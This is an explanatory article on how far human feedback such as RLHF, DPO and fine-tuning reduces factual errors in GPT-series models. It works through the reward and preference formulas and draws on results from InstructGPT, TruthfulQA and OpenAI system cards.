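# How far human feedback corrects the errors of large language models: error rates across GPT generations and the limits of correction

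## What counts as an error, and what is human feedback?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The best-known family is the GPT series from the American company OpenAI, which began in 2018, reached GPT-6 in 2026 and powers the chatbot ChatGPT. These models write fluently, but some of what they write is false. Developers try to reduce these false statements with human feedback. People rate, rank, rewrite or flag a model's answers, and the developer uses those judgments to train or test the next model. The error rates that OpenAI reports have fallen since GPT-3, which it released in 2020. How much of this fall can be attributed to human feedback depends on what counts as an error and what each kind of feedback does to a model.

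### From predicted words to a trained model

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities. The model produces a date of birth the same way it produces a comma, without looking anything up unless the developer has connected a search tool.

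In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The result is called a base model. OpenAI's public explainer, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Large models rarely get spelling or brackets wrong because these follow regular patterns, but they will produce a plausible date for a little-known person's birthday even though no pattern predicts it. In the research paper behind the explainer, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Researchers call this a hallucination, meaning a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its source.

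A base model only continues text. Supervised fine-tuning brings it closer to answering questions by training it further on example answers that people have written or corrected. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), a technical account of generative models, this stage adds little raw ability and mostly shapes how the model responds. Next comes preference training, which covers any training on human comparisons of answers. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then trains the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the comparisons without a separate reward model. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as writing a valid proof or code that passes its tests, so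 the reward doesn't depend on a person's opinion of the answer.

Few companies publish their full training recipe, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected high-quality text and another 100 billion of long documents. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning followed. The whole process took roughly 56 days, 47 for the base model and 9 for everything after it, including repeated runs to find good settings. So the model had learned most of its factual knowledge before anyone compared two of its answers. It is also hard to tell from a stage's name who supplied the data. For example, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3's reasoning model includes synthetic examples.

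OpenAI gives less detail. The training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model, states that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. It does not specify how much of the reward comes from human judgment and how much from automatic checks.

### What can be wrong with an answer

The most obvious kind of error is a false statement about the world, such as a wrong birthday or an invented court case. A model can also add material that isn't in a document when the user has asked it to work only from that document. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) calls the first kind of error "open-domain hallucination" when the model states it confidently, and the second kind "closed-domain hallucination".

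A statement can have one of these faults without the other. If an article describes a bridge without giving the year it opened, and a model's summary adds the correct year, that statement is true but the article does not support it. If the article gives the wrong year and the summary repeats it, the statement is false but faithful to its source.

Studies define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations differently, so two reported rates of "extrinsic hallucination" can measure different things. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keeps an older scheme, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source document and an extrinsic one adds material that can't be verified against it. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the HalluLens benchmark redefined "intrinsic" to cover anything the supplied text does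 not support, and "extrinsic" to mean unsupported by what should have been in the model's pretraining data. The correct but unsupported year in the bridge summary is extrinsic under the older scheme and intrinsic under the newer one.

Faulty reasoning is a third kind of error, because a model can have every relevant fact available and still reach the wrong conclusion. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to be there to be washed. The team also wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question described a person who could be either of the two, then added one fact that ruled one of them out. Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and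 DeepSeek models, all without web search, chose wrongly between 2.5% and 37% of the time when they had to give only a name. The researchers designed the questions to trip models up, so these rates don't measure how often models make mistakes in ordinary use. When asked about the relevant facts separately, the models got them right in many of the cases they had failed, which suggests that many of the errors would have remained even if the models had been taught more facts. Faulty code also belongs in this category, because a program can fail to work without stating anything false.

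The distinction matters for feedback because it determines who can spot the error. Running the tests exposes much broken code, and anyone who has the article can check a summary against it. Catching a false claim about an obscure enzyme takes a specialist or someone willing to look it up. A person with neither the knowledge nor the time may well rate the answer highly.

### What people supply, and where it goes

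*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for later work at OpenAI. The team hired about 40 contractors to help turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The contractors wrote example answers to users' requests, called demonstrations, which were used for supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts. They also made comparisons by ranking between four and nine machine-written answers to the same request. Rankings on about 33,000 prompts trained the reward model, which then scored answers during reinforcement learning on a further 31,000 prompts without human labels. These datasets are tiny compared with those used in pretraining.

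A demonstration shows the model what to write. A comparison gives it much less information, only that a labeller judged one answer better than another, and the labeller need not explain why. If the preferred answer contains a false sentence, the comparison does not show which sentence is false.

Corrections and critiques give more information than comparisons. A labeller who rewrites an answer, or explains in words what is wrong with it, can point to the false sentence and replace it. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, cites a finding that written feedback takes labellers only about three times as long as a comparison, and describes it as more informative. It adds that fitting such feedback into RLHF is not straightforward, because the method needs a number to maximise and written criticism does not provide one. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement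 Learning* (2024) observes that developers have trained reward models on comparisons alone but generally combine corrections with another type of feedback.

"Feedback" in a developer's report does not always mean that a person read the answer. For closed-domain hallucinations, *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a loop in which GPT-4 answered a prompt, listed the hallucinations in its answer, rewrote the answer without them and checked the result, for up to five rounds. If the final check found no hallucinations, OpenAI added the original and the rewrite to the reward model's training data as a comparison, with the rewrite as the better answer. People designed this loop, but the model made the corrections. *RL4F* (2023), a study of automated critiques, likewise supplemented human-written critiques with synthetic ones where people had written none.

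Ordinary users give the least detailed feedback: a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a report that something is wrong. This feedback is easy to collect, but a thumbs-down does not identify which of a dozen statements is false or provide the correct information. The user may also be mistaken, so someone has to review the feedback before it is of much use.

Human feedback differs not only in type but also in whether it is used to train a model or only to test it. Demonstrations and comparisons are mostly used for training. InstructGPT's contractors also scored answers for quality from 1 to 7 and marked whether each contained a hallucination, and Ouyang and colleagues used these judgments to evaluate the finished models. When helpfulness and truthfulness conflicted, the team prioritised helpfulness in training but asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

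User flags are used both to measure errors and to train models. For GPT-4, OpenAI reviewed answers that users had complained about, established the correct facts where it could, and tested new models against them. It also collected flagged ChatGPT conversations and additional labelled comparisons to train its reward models. Later system cards report results on de-identified conversations that users marked as containing a factual error, here called user-flagged conversations. Using the same conversation for training and testing would spoil the test, so InstructGPT's developers split their data by user to keep anyone's prompts from appearing in both sets.

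Human feedback can also affect which model answers a request without changing the models themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The router's training signals include which responses users prefer and when they switch models by hand. A user who switches after a wrong answer may therefore get a better model next time.

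### Counting errors

A model can make fewer errors by knowing more, by declining to answer more often, or by saying less. Only the first gives the reader more correct information, and a single error rate does not show which one happened.

SimpleQA is a set of factual questions with one right answer each. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which separates errors from abstentions. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. Abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". In a comparison that OpenAI published, the small reasoning model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%, so it made about two thirds fewer errors with slightly lower accuracy.

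That is still an improvement, because the newer model did not abstain at random. It correctly answered 46% of the questions it attempted, compared with 24% for the older model. Useful abstention depends on calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Abstaining without calibration is easy but not useful. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors.

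Longer answers contain many statements, so they need different measures. The claim-level error rate is the share of individual factual claims that are false. The response-level error rate is the share of whole answers with at least one error, though some reports count only major errors. For GPT-5, OpenAI had a language model with web access extract the claims from each answer and check them. Human checkers agreed with the model's verdicts 75% of the time. When staff examined the disagreements, they found that the model tended to catch more real errors than the human checkers did. Disagreement over a quarter of the verdicts leaves considerable doubt about the absolute error rates, but it matters less when comparing two models marked by the same grader.

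Simple arithmetic links the two measures. If an answer contains $n$ claims, each false with probability $p$ and independent of the rest, then all of them are true with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the answer contains at least one error with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Take ten claims. Cutting $p$ from 6% to 4% removes a third of the false claims, yet the share of faulty answers falls only from 46% to 34%. The longer the answer, the less of the improvement a reader who wants an error-free answer will notice:

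| Claims per answer | Faulty answers if 6% of claims are false | Faulty answers if 4% of claims are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 4% |
| 3 | 17% | 12% |
| 10 | 46% | 34% |
| 50 | 95% | 87% |

In the chart data that OpenAI published for GPT-5, the older GPT-4o got 12.9% of its claims wrong and made 6.8 correct claims per answer, which implies about 7.8 claims in all. From these numbers, the formula predicts that about 66% of answers contain an error, but the reported figure is 20.6%. Part of the gap arises because the claim-level figure includes minor errors, while the response-level figure includes only major ones. Errors probably also cluster in the same answers. For example, an answer that confuses two people with the same name gets several facts wrong at once, while other answers have no errors.

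When the length of a model's answers changes, the share of answers with an error can overstate or understate its improvement. The fast GPT-5 model, gpt-5-main, had a claim-level error rate about a quarter below GPT-4o's, but 44% fewer answers with a major error. It also made fewer claims, so it had fewer chances to make an error, and gave the reader 5.9 correct claims per answer instead of 6.8. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports the opposite effect for a later model. On user-flagged conversations, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer. Under the formula, if answers grow from ten claims to fifteen while $p$ falls from 6% to 4%, the share of faulty answers stays at 46%.

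## How does a human judgment change what the model says?

Suppose a rater sees two answers to the question "When did the Forth Bridge open?" One gives 1890, which is right, and the other gives 1882, the year construction began. The rater picks 1890. Training adjusts a model's parameters to raise or lower a number, so developers must first turn many such choices into a score. They then adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

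### From a choice to a score

The usual way to do this is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden score and that people tend to prefer the answer with the higher one. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is

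$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters. If 1890 scores 2 and 1882 scores 0, the formula gives $\sigma(2)\approx 0.88$, so about 88 raters in 100 would pick 1890. Equal scores would give 50%.

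A reward model computes the scores. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $D$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected, $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the set. If the reward model gives 1890 a score of 2 and 1882 a score of 0, a rater who picks 1890 adds a loss of 0.13, while one who picks 1882 adds 2.13 and training moves the scores much more.

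For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues got 6 to 36 such pairs from each ranking. Their labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose rankings were not in their training data about 70% of the time. A reward model's score is therefore a fair estimate of what a rater would choose, and accuracy affects it only when raters notice and care about errors. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the team behind ChatGPT, told UC Berkeley's Kara Manke in 2023 that the models were trained to produce "a single message that gets high approval from a human reader".

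The size of a score gap can also mislead, because it reflects how consistently people prefer one answer to the other, not how wrong the rejected answer is. If raters reject a date that is eight years off as often as one that is a century off, both get the same low score.

### From the score to the next answer

OpenAI trained its language model to write high-scoring answers with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The goal is to find the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

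$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally after supervised fine-tuning. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for differing from the reference model, and the positive number $\beta$ sets its weight. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers that the model in training generates. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability.

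InstructGPT's method comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from settling on one kind of answer, and it keeps answers close to those the reward model was trained on. A reward model can give strange text a high score because nobody compared text like it. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, practitioners watch the divergence during training because a very large value usually points to a bug or a broken model.

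The best possible solution to this problem has a simple form, which Rafailov and colleagues use as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides the results by their total, $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If a third possible answer, "I don't know", has a score of 1 and $\beta=1$, the multipliers are about 7.4 for the right date, 2.7 for "I don't know" and 1 for the wrong date. The table shows the results for a reference model that gives the right date 30% of the time for the Forth Bridge but only 1% of the time for an obscure footbridge. It also shows what happens if raters dislike "I don't know" so much that it scores −1, below a wrong date.

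| Question and answer | Before | After, if "I don't know" scores 1 | After, if "I don't know" scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forth Bridge: right date | 30% | 68% | 79% |
| Forth Bridge: "I don't know" | 20% | 17% | 3% |
| Forth Bridge: wrong date | 50% | 15% | 18% |
| Footbridge: right date | 1% | 5% | 8% |
| Footbridge: "I don't know" | 20% | 39% | 8% |
| Footbridge: wrong date | 79% | 56% | 84% |

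These figures are for the ideal solution, which real training approaches in many small steps and may not reach. The table also treats all wrong dates as one answer with one score.

For the Forth Bridge, the model could already produce the right date, and the reward made it the usual answer. The right date for the footbridge got the same sevenfold boost, but it started out so unlikely that it remained rare. Most of the drop in wrong answers about the footbridge came from abstention, which depended entirely on how raters scored "I don't know". When they scored it below a wrong date, the model gave more wrong dates than before any feedback, even though raters still preferred right dates to wrong ones.

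A smaller $\beta$ would raise the probability of the footbridge's correct date further. At $\beta=0.25$, the formula gives 72%. But the reward model would have to score that date as correct, and the language model would have to generate it during training, which it initially does in about 1% of attempts. Even then, the model would have learned only that footbridge's date, which wouldn't help it date other footbridges.

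Other changes carry over to other questions. A model can learn to answer briefly, to sound less certain, or to say "I don't know" when no single answer stands out. It can also get better at using facts it learned in pretraining. That matters because, in the scientist questions from Hu and colleagues, the models often got the relevant facts right when asked about them separately but still chose the wrong person.

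### Skipping the reward model

Reinforcement learning on a large model is expensive, because the model has to keep writing new answers and a second model has to score them. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round this. They rearranged the formula for the best solution so that it expresses the score in terms of the language model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

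$Z(x)$ is very hard to calculate, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so that term cancels. For the model in training, call the remaining logarithm $h_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. It is positive for answers that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. Using $\beta h_\theta$ as the score in the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

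$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

The other symbols mean what they did before. The language model now trains directly on the comparisons. At the start it is identical to the reference model, so $h_\theta$ is zero for both answers and the loss for the Forth Bridge pair is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Each update makes 1890 more likely relative to 1882. The update is stronger when the ratio of the model's probability to the reference model's is higher for 1882 than for 1890. With $\beta=1$, the loss falls to 0.13 once the odds of 1890 against 1882 have grown by a factor of 7.4, which matches the 88% preference implied by the reward scores of 2 and 0.

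If none of the compared answers is an abstention such as "I don't know", direct preference optimization (DPO) changes the probability of abstaining only as a side effect. Its loss also has no term for truth. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) tested standard DPO on seven open-weight models. The hallucination rate, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, rose in five of them and fell in two.

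### Can correct examples teach a model to guess?

In a talk at UC Berkeley in April 2023, Schulman argued that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to make things up even when the example answers are true. The method seems safer than preference training because people write those answers and can check them.

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman described a pretrained model in the talk as containing something like a graph of facts, which fine-tuning teaches it to turn into answers. If an example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and the model has already learned that it is science fiction, the example teaches it to give that answer. But if an example asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the answer, *Solo*, was not in the pretraining text, the model learns to give a confident answer it has no basis for. The person who wrote the example can't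 prevent this, because they don't know which facts the model has learned. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model trains on the answers of a larger one that has learned more facts.

Reinforcement learning differs because the model writes its own answers. If it makes up film titles, most will be wrong and score badly, so over time it should learn to answer when it has the fact and abstain when it doesn't. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, described a scoring scheme that would teach this: a high score for a right answer, a lower one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-c$. Answering then raises the model's average score only if the probability that its answer is right, $p$, is greater than $c/(1+c)$. With $c=3$, it should answer only when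 it is more than 75% likely to be right. With $c=0$, it should always guess.

Goldberg pointed out that, in practice, a model that never writes "I don't know" can never be rewarded for it, so it needs some examples of abstention first. Readers raised bigger objections in the comments. One pointed out that in InstructGPT's published results, supervised fine-tuning had reduced hallucinations rather than increased them. Another asked why a model wouldn't learn the new fact if all its parameters are being updated.

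Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this argument in a controlled experiment. They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out which answers the model could already give, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time taking the model's top answer and 16 random samples. They labelled a fact "Unknown" if the model never gave the right answer, which was the case for 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of questions with correct answers, varying the share of Unknown facts in each set.

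The model learned the new facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about facts it already had. When the researchers stopped training at the point where the model did best on separate questions, it had learned few of the Unknown facts, and they had done almost no harm. With longer training, it learned them all and got worse at other questions. When half the training set was Unknown, accuracy on test questions fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. After long training on only Unknown facts, the model correctly answered just 56% of the test questions it had reliably got right before fine-tuning. The test questions were not in the training data, so the lost accuracy was on facts the model had learned in pretraining. The researchers also found that accuracy fell linearly as the model learned more Unknown examples.

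The model does learn the new fact, but Schulman was right about the danger. Fine-tuning also helped the model use knowledge it already had. The best results came from training on examples that the base model got right only some of the time. This gave 70% accuracy on test questions that the base model also answered inconsistently, compared with 60% after training on facts it always got right.

The team then replaced the answers to the Unknown examples with "I don't know". The model now answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. Out of all the questions, right answers fell from 43% to 36% and wrong answers from 57% to 22%. Longer training no longer reduced its accuracy on the questions it answered. This result weakens the second half of Schulman's argument, because the model learned to abstain by copying examples, without any reward. This worked only because the researchers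 had first tested which questions the model could already answer, using 170 queries per example. Reinforcement learning can skip that testing if it has a scorer that can tell right answers from wrong ones.

That scorer can fail in the same way as the model it trains. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2024 study from UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind, found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers attached to unfamiliar examples in its training data. The study also reports that reward models hallucinate, and that this can badly undermine reinforcement learning aimed at factual accuracy. A reward model trained on nothing about the footbridge has to guess whether a date for it deserves a high score.

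Gekhman and colleagues had tested only one model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and saw the same pattern. Accuracy on facts the model already knew peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned new ones. When the training set contained no new facts, accuracy held steady.

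The damage from fine-tuning on unknown facts seems to come mainly from new facts overwriting similar old ones. The same researchers tested the cause by teaching models large numbers of invented facts. When the invented places had realistic names, such as a city called Bergadena in Greece, the models began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the places had random codes for names, the models forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. If fine-tuning simply taught a habit of answering whether or not the model knows the answer, both kinds of facts should have done similar damage. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding, that newly learned answers also become more probable in unrelated contexts.

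A penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model, much like the one in RLHF, cut the 15-point loss to about 2 points and still let the model learn the new facts. So part of what looked like a learned habit of guessing is forgetting, which developers can largely prevent. But Kaplan and colleagues counted errors only on questions the model had answered correctly before. Schulman also worried about questions the model could never answer, and the experiment doesn't settle what happens with those.

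Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, offer better evidence on that point, from longer answers in a public collection of crowdsourced conversations. They broke each example answer into claims and asked the base model, Qwen 3 4B, several questions about each claim. Another model then rewrote each answer without the claims that the base model couldn't recall consistently, or replaced it with a refusal if too little was left. Only about a fifth of the factual claims failed the recall test, but fine-tuning on the rewritten answers changed the model's behaviour a great deal. When asked for biographies of 500 people, the model trained on the original answers refused 4 times, and those people's Wikipedia pages supported 36% of its claims. The model trained on the rewritten answers refused 252 times, and the pages supported 56% of its claims.

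Almost all of those refusals were about people for whom the ordinary model had made things up, so the second model had learned something about the limits of its knowledge. It also made about half as many supported claims, 2,561 against 5,061. On a broader test covering 500 people, places and other subjects, the share of supported claims rose less, from 77% to 84%, and the model refused some questions about well-known subjects that it could have answered. Schulman was right that examples beyond a model's knowledge encourage it to guess. Removing them makes the model more cautious but doesn't teach it the missing facts.

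### One verdict for a whole answer

The Forth Bridge question was easy to score because the answer was a single date, but most chatbot answers are longer. Suppose a rater compares two ten-sentence histories of the bridge and prefers the one without the false date. The difficulty in training is identifying which parts of each history led to that preference. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

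Stiennon and colleagues gave their model one reward for the whole summary rather than for each sentence, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with whole responses. The drift penalty applies to each token, but it measures only how far the wording has moved from the reference model's, so it can't locate a false date. PPO uses an additional network that predicts the final score from the text so far. This can help locate the error if the prediction drops when the false date appears, but only if the reward model would give the answer a lower score because of that date.

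DPO has the same problem. Its loss uses only the total log-probability of each answer, summed over its tokens. When the rejected history contains nine true sentences and one false one, the update pushes down the probability of all ten. If the preferred history contains an error that the rater missed, the update makes that error more likely.

Over many comparisons, some of this evens out. True sentences appear in both winning and losing answers, while false ones should appear more often in losing answers, provided that raters catch them. The number of comparisons needed depends on how much a single error affects the verdict. Suppose raters usually overlook a false date, so that it lowers an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 45%. It would take about 400 comparisons for that difference to reach twice its standard error (the typical size of chance variation), whereas a single written correction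 would provide the same information.

Raters also consider qualities other than accuracy. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, labellers scored summaries separately for coverage, accuracy and coherence. Training on human feedback improved all three, coverage the most. People preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones more often than they preferred the supervised model's, but the trained model also wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the difference. A rater may prefer an answer because it is both fuller and more accurate, and the reward model cannot directly separate the two reasons.

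Schulman saw this as a serious obstacle to using reward to teach a model when to abstain. According to The Decoder, he said that long answers usually mix true and false statements, and that in an extreme case a hundred lines of code may contain one mistake. The labeller may not have the information to find it, and a ranking doesn't record how serious it is.

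## Does the same model make fewer errors after training on human feedback?

A newer GPT model differs from an older one in its pretraining as well as its feedback, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the feedback. A fairer test measures the errors of one pretrained model before and after training on human feedback. OpenAI published such comparisons for GPT-3 in 2022 and, in less detail, for GPT-4 in 2023. Its figures for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 compare one finished model with another, so the older results are still the best place to start.

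### GPT-3 with demonstrations and with RLHF

Ouyang and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-3: the original, one fine-tuned only on contractors' demonstrations, and InstructGPT, which was also trained with RLHF. The comparison isolates the effect of RLHF closely but not exactly, because the two fine-tuned versions were trained differently on the demonstrations. The supervised version was trained on them for 16 passes, while InstructGPT started RLHF after only two passes, with some pretraining text mixed in.

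The contractors came through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, nearly nine in ten had a degree, and the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi. The researchers screened for people who noticed sensitive content and ranked answers much as they did themselves. They did not test specialist knowledge, but generally told labellers to skip tasks that needed expertise they lacked. The labellers' rankings for about 33,000 prompts contain between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs of answers, depending on how many answers each ranking covered. To save money, the team assigned most comparisons to only one labeller each.

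The best-known result concerns closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a supplied text. Labellers found made-up material in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 post that announced the models, gives rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 17.2% for InstructGPT and 7.8% for a supervised model trained on demonstrations alone. It does not explain why its InstructGPT figure differs from the paper's 21%. On either figure, InstructGPT, which was also trained with RLHF, made things up more than twice as often as the supervised model.

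Two features of the training probably contributed. Half of the demonstrations that contractors wrote for their own prompts were no longer than 18 tokens, and a model that imitates such short answers has few chances to add anything. The labellers who ranked answers for RLHF put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness, which favours fuller answers. Labellers did prefer InstructGPT's answers to the supervised model's.

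### Misconceptions and abstentions

To test whether models' statements about the world were true, which closed-domain tasks don't measure, the team used questions from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). Its 817 questions cover subjects such as health, law and finance, and some people would answer each one wrongly because of a common misconception. One asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. In the original study, people answered 94% of the questions truthfully, compared with 58% for the best model. The largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin, Hilton and Evans attributed this to models learning misconceptions from the web text they imitate. They thought that fine-tuning with a goal other than imitation would help more than making models bigger.

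TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so graders also mark whether each answer is informative. The table shows how automatic graders marked answers from the largest versions of GPT-3, which have 175 billion parameters. The plain prompt contains six sample questions with answers. The cautious prompt adds an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Ouyang and colleagues published the share of true answers and the share that were both true and informative, and the other columns are calculated from these by subtraction. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

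| Prompt and model | False | True but uninformative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: GPT-3 | 72% | 3% | 25% |
| Plain: supervised model | 49% | 24% | 27% |
| Plain: RLHF only | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Plain: InstructGPT | 29% | 2% | 69% |
| Cautious: GPT-3 | 56% | 20% | 24% |
| Cautious: supervised model | 15% | 65% | 21% |
| Cautious: RLHF only | 6% | 36% | 59% |
| Cautious: InstructGPT | 39% | 30% | 32% |

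With the plain prompt, the supervised model gave far fewer false answers than GPT-3, but almost all of the drop came from giving uninformative answers instead. Gekhman and colleagues later saw a similar shift when they trained a model to answer "I don't know". RLHF, by contrast, nearly eliminated GPT-3's uninformative answers and still halved its false ones, so the model gave the true answer rather than the misconception much more often.

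The two RLHF rows differ in whether the reinforcement learning included ordinary pretraining text. Without it, RLHF had made the model worse at some reading comprehension tests. On SQuAD, for example, its score without worked examples dropped from 64 to 44. The team added pretraining text to fix this, which brought the score back up to 60, and named the resulting model InstructGPT. The change also led to more false answers on TruthfulQA, especially with the cautious prompt, where they rose from 6% to 39%. Training on web text again may have brought back some of the imitation that Lin and colleagues had blamed for the problem.

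With the cautious prompt, InstructGPT gave 11 percentage points more useful answers than the supervised model, but also 24 percentage points more false ones. Which model is better depends on how much a false answer matters. If a useful answer scores 1 point and an empty one scores 0, the supervised model scores higher once the penalty for a false answer exceeds about 0.45 points.

People's preferences were a poor guide to the truthfulness of the smallest InstructGPT model, which had 1.3 billion parameters. Labellers preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Yet on TruthfulQA, human graders rated the small InstructGPT slightly below a GPT-3 model of the same size. InstructGPT models could also accept a false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the largest one cited "some experts" and listed several theories.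 Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their training prompts contained too few questions with false premises.

### The same exam scores, but worse calibration

*GPT-4 Technical Report* compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on TruthfulQA. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, while the RLHF model did much better. The questions had been public since 2021, and OpenAI did not check whether any were in the RLHF data, so some of the gain could come from training on the test questions.

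Training on human feedback barely changed exam scores. OpenAI gave the base model and the RLHF model the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, including law school admission tests, school-leaving exams and wine qualifications. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. A few answers can produce a large percentage change on a short exam. In microeconomics, the score fell from 90% to 77%, a difference of four answers out of 30.

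Calibration got clearly worse. OpenAI measured it on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the options with how often those options were right. The two matched closely in the base model but no longer did after RLHF and the rest of the training.

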